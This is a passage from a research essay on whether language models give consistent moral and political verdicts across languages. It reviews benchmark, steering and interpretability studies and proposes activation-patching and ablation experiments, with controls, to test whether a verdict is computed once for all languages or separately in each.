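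First, let severity be identical in English and Chinese, with a threshold of 0 in English and 0.25 in Chinese. This is a threshold shift. A verdict flips only if the severity lies between the two thresholds, so the share of flips is

$$\Phi(0.25) - \Phi(0) \approx 0.599 - 0.500 \approx 0.10$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $z$. Every flip goes from "wrong" in English to "acceptable" in Chinese, and the ranking of cases is intact.

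Now let both thresholds be 0, but let the two severities differ somewhat from case to case, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.95. For two normal variables, the share of cases that fall on opposite sides of zero is

$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi} \approx \frac{0.318}{3.142} \approx 0.10$$

Here the model has reordered some cases, and half of the flips go in each direction. Agreement is 90 per cent in both situations, but the causes differ.

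| Cause | Wrong only in English | Wrong only in Chinese | All flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold shift | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Reordered cases | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Both at once | 11% | 2% | 13% |

A researcher can therefore learn more by counting the two kinds of flip separately than by reporting agreement. The standard tool is McNemar's test, which excludes the matching verdicts and checks whether the flips are more lopsided than expected by chance. With 100 flips, a split of 60 to 40 is about the smallest that would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

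Under this model, about 4.5 per cent of verdicts flip even at a correlation of 0.99. The number of flips depends heavily on the cases. If the researcher chooses contested stories, so that severity has half the spread around the English threshold, the same threshold shift flips 19 per cent of verdicts. If the stories mostly describe clear wrongs, with an average severity of 2 and the original spread, the shift flips fewer than 2 per cent. One language model could thus score 81 per cent agreement on one set of questions and 98 per cent on another with no change in its standards, which makes scores from different benchmarks hard to compare.

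Verdicts alone can't show whether the threshold moved in Chinese or the model found every case slightly less serious, because both would produce the same verdicts. Li and colleagues report this kind of pattern, where a model's priorities stay fairly stable across languages while severity shifts. Flips in both directions are ambiguous for a different reason, since bad translations and random sampling also cause them. A fair test would ask the model the same question twice in English and count those flips too.

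### Swiss ballots in four languages

Switzerland's national languages make it a good place to study which way a model's answers change between languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on questions from Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. These are political questions, but like moral ones they ask what should be done. Agreement here means that a model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every language in which it answered.

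| Model | Same answer in all languages | Lowest share of "yes" answers | Highest share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 46% (Italian, Romansh) | 48% (German, French) |
| Claude | 93.8% | 46% (French) | 50% (German, Italian) |
| Grok | 83.3% | 6% (German) | 17% (French) |
| DeepSeek | 81.2% | 54% (German) | 60% (French) |
| Llama | 58.3% | 54% (French) | 94% (Italian) |
| Mistral | 50.0% | 17% (German) | 82% (Romansh) |

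The percentages are based on 48 votes, and GPT-5.4 changed its answer between languages on one of them. That consistency is notable because GPT-5.4 answered "yes" about half the time, so unrelated answers in the four languages would all have matched on only about 13 per cent of votes. Grok's 83 per cent is less impressive because Grok nearly always answered "no", and unrelated answers at its rates would have matched on about 61 per cent.

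McNemar tests found one-sided flips only in Llama and Mistral. Llama's flips involved Italian, where it answered "yes" to 94 per cent of the questions. That looks like a threshold shift, but it could come from a general tendency to say "yes" in Italian rather than a leaning on Swiss politics. Rewording the questions so that "yes" means rejecting the proposal would separate the two explanations, since a habit of saying "yes" would persist while a political leaning would produce "no" answers.

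Mistral's figures are harder to interpret because it refused 42 per cent of the Romansh questions. Its 82 per cent is based on about 28 answers, and would have been about 48 per cent if the refusals had counted as "no".

Qwen, DeepSeek and Command A changed their answers on 17 to 23 per cent of votes, with no significant lean in either direction. Reordering would produce this pattern, but with 48 votes the test can detect only very lopsided flips, so it could easily have missed smaller threshold shifts.

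These results fit those of *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), which found that large models were relatively consistent across translations, with some exceptions. The study also found that people were about as inconsistent as the models on rewordings and related questions, but it did not test people across translations because it is difficult to find participants who speak several languages.

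### Different verdicts with similar reasons

The largest body of behavioural evidence on moral questions comes from *One Model, Many Morals*, which concludes that verdicts differ between languages while the reasoning behind them is much more alike. The study covers 13 models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 2 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers machine-translated two English collections of moral scenarios and one Chinese collection into the study's other languages. They also used UniMoral, whose scenarios and judgments came from people in each of the six language communities.

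On the scenarios of English origin, models' verdicts in English differed from their verdicts in Spanish 18 per cent of the time, in Russian 20 per cent and in Chinese 21 per cent. On the Chinese collection, English and Chinese verdicts differed in 18 per cent of cases. These rates combine flips in both directions, so we can't use them to distinguish a threshold shift from a reordering. On UniMoral, English, Spanish and Russian verdicts differed in only 9 to 13 per cent of cases, but if each community wrote its own stories, these differences may not be flips.

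The researchers scored the verdicts against human judgments with weighted F1, where 1 is a perfect match. On UniMoral, the average was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Part of this gap probably comes from unreadable answers or one repeated answer rather than moral disagreement. On a set where both answers are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33, and some individual scores are near 0.1. In the trainer example, the Hindi run produced no usable verdict.

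The scores on the Chinese collection need similar caution. The highest average was 0.51, in Russian, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. If the right answers were evenly split, guessing would score about as well, so the order of the languages means little.

To compare the reasoning across languages, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B label the explanations written by Qwen3.5-27B, the best-scoring model. Llama marked which of 15 stages of reasoning were present, such as identifying the people affected, and how much each of ten ethical theories influenced the explanation. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on overall well-being, had the strongest influence in every language except Hindi, where deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, came first. The stages of reasoning were also broadly similar across languages. An expert independently labelled 40 explanations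 in English and Hindi, and the labels mostly matched Llama's.

The convergence is real, but the experiment's design produces part of it. Many of the prompts named an ethical theory. The Hindi prompt for one dataset, for example, describes the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and a model given that prompt in six languages will give utilitarian reasons in all six. The labels are also coarse. The English and Russian answers about the trainer could receive similar labels even though one cites her need for rest and the other her inefficiency. Finally, the disagreement figures pool 13 models while the analysis of reasons covers one, so the two parts of the conclusion are based on different evidence. A stricter test would compare Qwen's reasons only on the stories where its judgment changed between languages.

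### Tracing the training text

In the same study, the researchers looked for the source of the shared reasoning. OLMo-2-32B is useful for this because its developers made its training text searchable. They compared the model's explanations with that text and collected the passages that matched word for word. The researchers did this for 26,382 English responses, 6,072 Chinese responses to the Chinese collection, and 970 responses to UniMoral in the other five languages.

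Only about 3 per cent of the words in the English responses were in such matches, and the share was similarly low in other languages. Of the matching text, 86 per cent was in the step-by-step reasoning and about 1 per cent in the verdict. Correct and incorrect answers had the same amount of overlap. The researchers conclude that the model generalizes from varied text rather than repeating memorized moral judgments.

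The low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search settings capped the density of matches at 5 per cent. Even extensive copying could not have produced a much higher figure.

The researchers also found that the matching documents were mostly in the language of the response: 97 per cent for English, 89 per cent for Chinese and 85 per cent for Spanish. They see this as similar reasoning emerging from different sources in each language. But text that matches a Spanish sentence word for word will nearly always be in a Spanish document, even if the model learned the idea from English. The most frequent matches for Chinese responses included pages from essay-writing services and a site about the video-game industry, which are unlikely sources of moral views. The researchers warn that matches do not establish causes. The tracing therefore can't show whether OLMo learned one standard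 from all its texts or a similar standard separately in each language.

### Equal scores and different answers

Zhou and colleagues assessed consistency differently, by comparing accuracy across languages. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral on 2,170 scenarios. On single-sentence scenarios, GPT-4 scored 96.5 per cent in English and 86.7 per cent in Vietnamese. They then ran Mann-Whitney tests, which check whether one group of values tends to be higher than another, and found that most comparisons between languages weren't significant. They interpreted this as inconsistency.

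A non-significant result means that the test failed to find a difference between the languages, so it can't be evidence that they differ. It isn't evidence that they are the same either, because the test may have had too little data to detect a difference. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found no significant difference between English and Chinese for most models on most cultural dimensions, and interprets this as a possible sign that the models give every user the same cultural profile.

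Accuracy is also the wrong measure here, because a model can score equally well in two languages and still give different answers, as *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) points out. On the longest scenarios, GPT-4 scored 91.1 per cent in English and 90.6 per cent in Chinese, so its answers in the two languages could have matched on anywhere from about 82 per cent to almost 100 per cent of the scenarios.

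A large difference in accuracy is more informative, because it sets a minimum on how many answers differ between languages. If a model scores 26 points higher in one language than in another on the same questions with the same key, at least 26 per cent of its answers must differ. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) reports a gap of this size for GPT-5.2 between its best and worst languages, when the prompt gave only definitions. The gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was under 12 points. A detailed rubric reduced the gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 11 points, possibly because it fixed a threshold that the model had otherwise set differently in each language.

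### Comparison with people's views

A model that gives different verdicts in Arabic and English may be adapting to its users. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* by comparing GPT-4o-mini's answers with responses to the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which ask people in many countries the same questions. The 13 items they used ask whether acts such as tax cheating, divorce or political violence are justifiable, rated from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model answered each item ten times in each language, and they averaged its answers.

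Each country's score is an average of the scores for its languages, weighted by how many people there answered the survey in each. Switzerland's score, for example, weights German at 70 per cent, French at 25 per cent and Italian at 5 per cent.

The model's answers varied considerably by language, but the variation didn't reproduce the differences between populations. Its answers matched the surveys best for Western European and English-speaking countries. The gap between Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries and the rest of the world was also smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys.

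The model condemned fare dodging, tax cheating and bribes in nearly every language. Its answers on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex clustered around the values of rich Western countries. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's own answers did. Vicario and colleagues contradict themselves about the second group of topics. They describe the model as more restrictive than people outside the West, but they also report that Western populations are more accepting and that the model's answers fall within the Western range. The model was probably more permissive than people outside the West.

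Some of the convergence follows from the method. Each language has one set of answers, so countries that share a language get similar scores. English answers make up 86 per cent of Kenya's score, so it can't be far from Britain's, regardless of what Kenyans think. This doesn't explain the clustering in languages spoken mainly in one country, but it probably exaggerates the overall effect. The study also covers one small model from an earlier generation.

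*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) looked for local adaptation using 15 stories whose moral assessment depends on how institutions work and nine control stories where it doesn't. If models learned speakers' experience of institutions along with their language, ratings of the institutional stories should have varied more between languages than ratings of the controls. In the first study, which covered nine languages, they did not, though a test with only 24 stories could easily miss a modest effect.

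*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) tested models in six languages on dilemmas about 12 Chinese social values. The models responded differently to the same dilemma depending on the language. Yet steering vectors for those values, built from hidden states in one language, also worked in others, which suggests that the languages share some internal representations.

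## Testing whether a moral verdict is computed once or once per language

A model whose verdicts mostly agree across languages, with occasional flips, could work in any of three ways.

Under the one-computation hypothesis, the same parts of the model compute how serious a case is in every language and compare the result with a single threshold, so the verdict differs between languages only when the model interprets two versions of a story differently. Under the separate-computations hypothesis, the model has learned one set of parts for judging English stories and another for Chinese ones, and their verdicts usually agree because both sets developed from similar texts. Under the shared-score hypothesis, the model uses the same parts to compute seriousness in every language, but the threshold for calling an act wrong depends on the language.

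Verdicts alone can't decide between them. The diverging verdicts and similar reasons in *One Model, Many Morals*, for example, could come from a shared score with different thresholds or from separate computations. The hypotheses do make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes something inside the model:

| Intervention | One computation | Separate computations | Shared score |
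|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the state for an English phrase about a wrong act into a Chinese run about a harmless one | The Chinese answer moves as far as it would with a Chinese state | The answer hardly moves | The answer moves as far as it would with a Chinese state |
| Copy the English state into the Chinese run of the same story, where the two verdicts differ | The Chinese verdict changes to the English one | The verdict hardly moves | The Chinese verdict stays as it was |
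| Remove the parts that English judgments depend on | Chinese judgments weaken as much as English ones | Only English judgments weaken | Chinese judgments weaken as much as English ones |
| Add a steering vector that makes English verdicts harsher | Chinese verdicts become harsher | Chinese verdicts may become harsher | Chinese verdicts become harsher |

The second row distinguishes a shared score from a single computation. Suppose the model condemns the parents in the paternity story in English and supports them in Chinese. If it misread the Chinese text, patching in the English state replaces that misreading with the English reading, and the verdict changes. If both runs reached the same severity and only the thresholds differ, the English state adds nothing new, and the Chinese threshold still produces "acceptable". These predictions hold only if the patch is made after the model has worked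 out the severity and before it applies the threshold.

Steering, in the last row, can't rule out any of the hypotheses, and most of the cross-language evidence on values comes from it.

### What produces a moral answer in English

A researcher has to find the parts that English judgments depend on before removing them. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) identifies these parts in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. These are seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, each in its original form and in a version trained further to follow instructions.

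The test starts with a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". A component that changes this answer may respond to the moral content, to any judgment of conduct (including manners or prudence), or only to the word "morally".

To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote minimal pairs of short phrases with a better and a worse version. A moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child at the playground with mocking one. An etiquette pair contrasts greeting the host of a party with avoiding the host. Others concern prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), taste, and the handling of evidence. In descriptive pairs, such as ones about a harvest, nobody's conduct is at issue. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept 227 based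 on the ratings: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive.

Each phrase appeared in two prompts, one ending in "is morally" and the other in "is". The score was the total probability of 14 approving next words, such as "justified", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The gap is the better version's score minus the worse version's, and it measures how much more approving the model's predictions are for the better version.

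The components they examined were attention heads. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which moves its own selection of information between tokens. Llama-3.2-1B has 512 of them. The researchers ran the worse version of a pair, copied in the output of one head from the run on the better version, and recorded the change in score. They then converted these changes into shares. If $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$,

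$$\mathrm{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

so the shares of all heads add up to 1 for every pair. The conversion matters because nearly every head had a larger raw effect on moral pairs than on the descriptive pairs of an earlier set. In most of the original models, the average raw effect was 1.5 to 2.3 times as large. A researcher who compared raw effects would have labelled most of the model "moral".

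For each model, the researchers picked ten heads that stood out on an earlier set of 73 moral pairs and tested them on new pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs under other norms, a ratio of 1.00 (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The heads that stood out on moral pairs therefore play the same role when a model judges a rude guest or a careless camper.

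The ten heads aren't even specific to conduct. The researchers also wrote pairs in which something good or bad simply happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the prompt didn't include "morally", the heads had as large a share on these pairs as on pairs about conduct.

The models depend on these heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average, the gap on moral pairs shrank by a median of 23 per cent with "morally" in the prompt and 18 per cent without it. On pairs under other norms, it shrank by 28 and 21 per cent respectively. The researchers also tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half of them acceptable ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half not. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between the two halves by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random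 heads.

Other parts of the model must account for the remaining 60 per cent or so. The result is also weaker when models answer by choosing between options labelled A and B. In that format, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models.

Features, the recognizable concepts that researchers extract from hidden states, were a poor guide to moral judgment. In seven of the models, the researchers collected features that separate moral prompts from neutral ones, but most of these features responded to the word "morally". The phrase "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them nearly as strongly as a moral phrase did, and a moral phrase without the word hardly activated them. The same problem could easily arise in a multilingual study. If an English prompt ends in "morally" and a Chinese prompt ends in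 its translation, a feature active in both may show only that the model shares the concept of that one word between the languages, as patching experiments have already shown for many other words.

The models nonetheless represent which norm is at stake. When the prompt ended in "is a matter of", they chose the annotators' norm for 81 to 92 per cent of the phrases. In the eight smaller models, the researchers used the Jacobian lens to find the direction associated with moral words, then removed it or replaced it with the direction for another norm. This reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight, and affected the other pairs less or not at all. The models seem to use one general mechanism for evaluation, with a small contribution from representing the matter as a moral one.

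### Moral categories in the hidden states

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied the moral content that such a mechanism might draw on. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For each of these six, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones in three models from the Allen Institute for AI. Each probe yields a direction in the space of hidden states.

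The cosines between the six directions would be close to 1 if the models had only a general detector for moral content, and near 0 if they treated the categories as unrelated. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts prepared in the same way, so the categories are distinct but related.

Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas that set two categories against each other, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because the proper procedure would take hours. Part of the direction for a dilemma lay in the plane of its two component directions, 2.7 times as much as for mismatched components, but most of it lay outside that plane. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the conflict and not a judgment that has already resolved it.

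That conclusion goes beyond the data, because a probe can separate dilemmas from neutral sentences without picking up a verdict, even if one is present. The directions are also uncertain, since each probe fitted more than 2,000 parameters to 32 training pairs for a category and at most 20 for a dilemma. The feature shared by the six categories may be emotional charge. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives firmer support for the categories themselves, because it also finds a distinct direction for each foundation and shows that changing these directions altered the models' moral behaviour.

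Neither result bears directly on the three hypotheses. A model could represent loyalty to family and care for a pregnant woman the same way in English and Chinese, and still have a separate procedure in each language for weighing one against the other.

### Value vectors that work in other languages

The closest evidence on several languages comes from steering experiments. *Same Values, Different Languages?* uses dilemmas about 12 Chinese social values, such as harmony, integrity and the rule of law. A language model wrote the dilemmas in Chinese from topics in the newspaper *People's Daily*, and students checked both the originals and the translations. In each dilemma, one option upholds a value and the other sacrifices it for something else.

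For each value, the researchers averaged a model's hidden states over the options that uphold it, subtracted the average over the other options, and scaled the result to length 1. They added this vector to the hidden states in the half of the layers where the two kinds of option differed most. The model then rated, from 0 to 4, how closely the option upholding the value matched what it would choose. The table gives the average scores, apparently as percentages of the maximum, with the gain from steering in brackets.

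| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 (+5.6) | 93.7 (+3.2) | 90.2 (+6.0) | 89.6 (+6.7) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 (+2.4) | 89.0 (+1.8) | 91.8 (+0.3) | 87.3 (+0.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 (+4.5) | 88.5 (+4.1) | 87.0 (+5.5) | 81.7 (+18.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 (+19.9) | 88.1 (+3.5) | 79.6 (+10.2) | 91.4 (+1.8) |

Before steering, the language had little effect on the Qwen models' ratings and a large effect on Mistral's. In one dilemma, the governor of a mountainous county must decide whether to allow resorts that would help the economy but damage wildlife habitats. Mistral rated approving the project 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

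In a separate experiment, the researchers built vectors from the Chinese dilemmas alone and applied them in five other languages. Scores rose in all five. They chart the increases without discussing their size, and conclude that the languages partly share representations of values.

The value study needs a control with random vectors but reports none. Adding almost any vector to a model's hidden states changes its answers somewhat, and in Kirtane and Huang's experiments, random vectors produced more than a quarter of the gain from language vectors. The value study compared its chosen layers only with randomly chosen layers, where the gain for Qwen3-8B was 0.5 points instead of 1.6. Gains of 0.3 or 0.4 points, like those of Qwen2.5-32B in Japanese and Russian, could easily be noise.

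Another weakness of the rating task is that the model always rates the option that upholds the value. A vector that makes the model more agreeable, or more inclined to give high numbers, would therefore raise the score without changing its values. This seems to have happened with Llama in Russian, where steering raised the score to 99.8, which means that the model gave nearly every option the highest rating. Another method in the same comparison gained 24.7 points there, for a total of 106.4, which is impossible if the scores are percentages.

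Two results make it likely that the vectors contain something about values. On a Chinese benchmark of open questions, where a model can't do better by agreeing with a given option, an automatic grader rated the steered models' answers as less harmful. Steering also lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on tests of general knowledge by at most half a point. Neither result tests the transfer between languages.

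Other teams have found transfer in the opposite direction. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) derived vectors for ten basic human values, such as tradition and benevolence, from models' answers to 26,334 questions from real users. Vectors from English text also changed the models' answers to a standard psychological questionnaire in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier reported that values could be controlled across languages, in a study of seven values, 16 languages and three model families.

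Such vectors usually capture more than the intended value. Han and colleagues found that vectors from models instructed to express a value also contain a component for following instructions, which affected even translation. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) steered three models along one of two dimensions that sociologists use to compare national cultures, and the models' answers also shifted along the other. The two dimensions are correlated in surveys of people, so the models may have learned the connection from human text. A vector that transfers from Chinese to Japanese may therefore do so because of something other than the value it is named after.

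### Why steering can't show a shared judgment

Even a perfectly controlled transfer would leave the main question open. Let $j_\ell$ be the part of the model that judges a story $x$ in language $\ell$, and let $r$ be the later layers that read the result and turn it into an answer. A steering vector $v$ comes in between:

$$\text{answer} = r\left(j_\ell(x) + v\right)$$

If $r$ is common to all languages, $v$ has a similar effect in all of them, whether or not $j_{\text{English}}$ and $j_{\text{Chinese}}$ have anything in common. Suppose the six judges, who have never met, share a clerk who announces all their decisions. Someone who bribes the clerk can change the announcements in all six languages, even though the judges decided separately. Successful steering therefore shows that the languages share $r$, but not that the model computes the verdict only once.

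In experiments on English, Liga and colleagues built a direction from the difference between the better and worse versions in pairs about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. In all 14 models, adding it to the hidden states at three quarters of the model's depth raised the scores of moral phrases, and also of descriptive phrases such as one about the taste of ripe strawberries, by 40 to 240 per cent of the usual gap. The same vector moves the judgments that strawberries taste good and that mocking a child is wrong, although these are reached from different information. A Chinese value vector that raises scores in Japanese may also be a general direction for approval.

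A vector that changes how a model weighs a particular consideration would be better evidence. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models English dilemmas in which the only way to help someone is to break a moral rule, then changed one detail, for example by replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family. Most changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Sauter and Schirmer also found a steering vector that makes a model more or less sensitive to these details.

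Unlike a direction for approval, this vector affects how differently the model judges two versions of a dilemma. If the English vector also made family ties count for more in Chinese dilemmas, the model would have to share at least part of the weighing between the two languages, not only the step that expresses the result.

### Copying a verdict from English into Chinese

Patching could test the judgment more directly, but no published study appears to have patched a moral verdict from one language into another. The closest precedent is a reading comprehension experiment in *Language Defaults Before Content*. It used multiple-choice questions that the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. The researchers copied the state at the last token from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time.

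The model then answered 22 per cent of the questions correctly at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. To find out what the state had contributed, the researchers tried two other sources. A state from a successful run on a different question gave 26 per cent, and an average over all successful runs gave 24 per cent, both close to chance for four options. Only the state from the matching question helped, so it must have contained information about that question.

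Their translation experiments show why these comparisons are necessary. Patching at layers 15 and 16 often switched the output to English, and it did so equally well with the matching state, a state from an unrelated sentence or the average. Without the comparisons, the switch would have looked like a transfer of the sentence's content.

For moral verdicts, the experiment could run as follows, with the pair about the crying child as the example.

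1. Translate the pairs into Chinese and have bilingual speakers check that the worse version is still worse, to about the same degree.
2. Run the Chinese phrase about comforting the child and record the log-odds of disapproving over approving Chinese words. Suppose they are −1.2, which corresponds to a 23 per cent chance of a disapproving word.
3. Copy in the state from the Chinese phrase about mocking the child, at the last token and one layer. Suppose the log-odds rise by 2.0, to 0.8 (69 per cent).
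4. Copy in the state from the English phrase about mocking the child instead. Suppose the log-odds rise by 1.6, to 0.4 (60 per cent).
5. Divide the second effect by the first. Here, 1.6 / 2.0 = 0.8.
6. Repeat this for every layer, and from Chinese into English.

A ratio near 1 means the rest of the Chinese run can use the English state just as well as a Chinese one, while a ratio near 0 means it can't use the English state at all. Dividing by the Chinese effect accounts for patches that would have little effect even within one language, for example in a layer where the last token's state doesn't yet contain any information about the phrase.

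The English state may also disturb the Chinese run simply by being English. To correct for this, a researcher can copy in the English phrase about *comforting* the child, which should leave the verdict alone. If this raises the log-odds by 0.2, that part of the effect has nothing to do with the judgment. With $m(a \leftarrow b)$ for the log-odds when phrase $a$ receives the state from phrase $b$, and with $+$ and $-$ for the better and the worse version, the corrected ratio is

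$$R = \frac{m(\mathrm{zh}^+ \leftarrow \mathrm{en}^-) - m(\mathrm{zh}^+ \leftarrow \mathrm{en}^+)}{m(\mathrm{zh}^+ \leftarrow \mathrm{zh}^-) - m(\mathrm{zh}^+)}$$

and comes to (1.6 − 0.2) / 2.0 = 0.7.

Averaging the numerator and the denominator over all pairs before dividing is better than averaging the ratios, because a single pair with a Chinese effect of 0.1 and an English effect of 0.4 would contribute a ratio of 4. An overall ratio of 0.8 could mean that every verdict transfers at four fifths of its strength, or that four fifths of the verdicts transfer completely and the rest not at all. The results for individual pairs would show which is the case.

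The meaning of the ratio also depends on which layer is patched. In the last layers, the state already contains the answer in a form close to a particular word, so a patch there tests only how the model puts a verdict into words. The useful layers are those where the verdict is forming. In the English experiments, the last token acquired half of the gap at about 53 per cent of the model's depth when the prompt left out "morally", and at 67 per cent when the prompt included it. In a 32-layer model, these points would be around layers 17 and 21.

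A patch at one layer may also fail for technical reasons. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which moves facts about capital cities between models trained on different languages, notes that later layers suppress a patch made only at the last token in a single layer. The paper therefore replaces the state at the country's name in every layer from a chosen one onwards, as Dumas and colleagues did for words. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses the same technique to track shared word concepts through training.

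For moral verdicts, a patch at the verb, "mocking", tests whether the Chinese run can use the English meaning of that word, which is likely given how well word concepts transfer. A patch at the last token tests whether it can use the English evaluation of the whole phrase.

### Removing the judging heads

A ratio near 1 still doesn't establish that the model computes the verdict once for all languages. The English state at the last token might already contain a verdict computed by a process specific to English, which a shared process then expresses in Chinese. Patching in earlier layers makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because nobody knows in advance where the model finishes computing the verdict and starts expressing it.

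Ablation can test whether the two languages depend on the same heads. A researcher would select ten heads using half of the English pairs and another ten using half of the Chinese pairs, then remove each set while the model judges the remaining pairs in both languages. Suppose that removing the heads selected in English shrinks the gap by 24 per cent in English and 21 per cent in Chinese, while removing ten random heads shrinks it by about 3 per cent. Then both languages depend on the same heads, contrary to the separate-computations hypothesis. If the Chinese gap shrank by only 3 per cent, Chinese judgments would depend on something else.

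Several problems from the English study would also affect this experiment. A model usually separates better from worse phrases less sharply in its weaker languages, so every head would have a smaller raw effect in Chinese, and all heads would look specific to English. Comparing each head's share of the total effect avoids this. Heads selected on English pairs would also tend to do better on English pairs by chance alone, so the experiment has to select heads in each language and test them in the other.

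The number of heads that the English and Chinese lists have in common would be a poor measure of whether the two languages share a mechanism. Liga and colleagues selected heads separately for the original and instruction-tuned versions of each model. Although the two versions have almost the same parameters, their lists had only two to five heads in common in five of the seven models, and eight and six in the two largest. Four heads in common between English and Chinese would therefore not rule out a shared mechanism.

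Even if a model uses the same heads in every language, it might still compute the verdict separately in each. The ten heads in the English study read mostly from the last words of the prompt and the words that differ between the two versions, and verbs like "mocking" sound bad on their own. A long story such as the paternity dilemma contains few such words, and the model has to weigh several people's claims. It could do that weighing separately in each language and pass the result to the same heads. The experiment would therefore have to include longer stories in which changing one fact reverses the verdict.

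### Controls

The same patching tests should also include pairs about manners, prudence and plain facts. If facts transfer from English to Chinese with a ratio of 0.8, then a ratio of 0.8 for moral verdicts means only that any state loses a fifth of its effect when moved between these languages. If facts transfer at 1.0, the missing fifth is specific to evaluation. Pairs about manners will probably behave like moral ones, because the same attention heads process both in English.

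Many studies of moral verdicts ask for "Y" or "N". If "Y" means "wrong" in both the English and Chinese prompts, a patch may transfer the letter and not the verdict. Researchers can separate the two by letting "Y" mean "wrong" in the English prompt and "acceptable" in the Chinese one. When they patch the state from an English run that answered "Y" into the Chinese run, the answer should be "N" if the state contains the verdict and "Y" if it contains only the letter. Repeating this at every layer would show where the model turns a verdict into a letter. The researchers should also run the test with ordinary evaluative words, since some models need the located heads for those but not for a choice between labels.

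In the English study, both versions of every pair have the same number of tokens in all 14 models, so each token in one version has a counterpart in the other. Chinese pairs can often meet this condition too. For example, 安慰 ("comfort") and 嘲笑 ("mock") both have two characters, though the token counts need checking in each model. Translations can't meet it, so between languages only the last token of a fixed prompt, or the end of the word that differs, has a clear counterpart.

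A researcher can copy in the average state for the same phrase in, say, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Spanish instead of the English state. If this works as well as the English state, what transferred does not depend on English input, though the model may still have converted all four languages into something close to English.

Another test uses the average state from many different English phrases about wrong acts. If the average works as well as the matching phrase, the state contains a general "bad" and nothing about the child. This outcome is more likely for verdicts than it was for the reading questions, because a state from another wrong act brings the same verdict, while a state from another reading question usually brought the wrong answer. In the layers where the matching phrase works better than the average, the model is still processing the particular case.

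A useful control is to add a vector to the original state that has the same length as the difference between the copied and original states, but a random direction. This shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the answer. The steering results on Chinese values lack this control, which takes very little compute.

### Starting from verdicts that flip

In every pair so far, the model agrees with people in both languages about which version is better. Studying only such pairs would repeat a limitation of the work on factual recall, which mainly covered facts that models already completed correctly. The model might usually share processing between languages when its verdicts in them agree, but not when they differ.

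The experiment also needs stories that get different verdicts in English and Chinese. The researcher patches between the two versions of each story. Suppose the log-odds of "wrong" are 0.5 in English and −0.4 in Chinese. If replacing the Chinese state with the English one raises the Chinese log-odds to about 0.5, the difference arose before the patched layer, probably when the model read the story. If the Chinese log-odds stay near −0.4, the difference arose later, as the shared-score hypothesis predicts. A better translation might fix a misreading, but it would not change a threshold that differs between languages.

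The log-odds value may also stay unchanged because the Chinese run cannot use English states at all. The ratio from the ordinary pairs checks for this. An unmoved flip counts as evidence for a threshold only when ordinary verdicts transfer well between the two languages at the same layer.

Translation adds noise to both outcomes. If a Chinese version made the parents sound kinder, the verdict would flip, and using the model's internal state from the English version would reverse the flip, just as it would if the model had misread the story. Several independent translations of each story would reveal this, because the flip should appear with only some of them.

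The model also has to give its verdict immediately after the story. If it writes out its reasons first, those hundreds of tokens influence the verdict too and can obscure the effect of a single patch at the end of the story.

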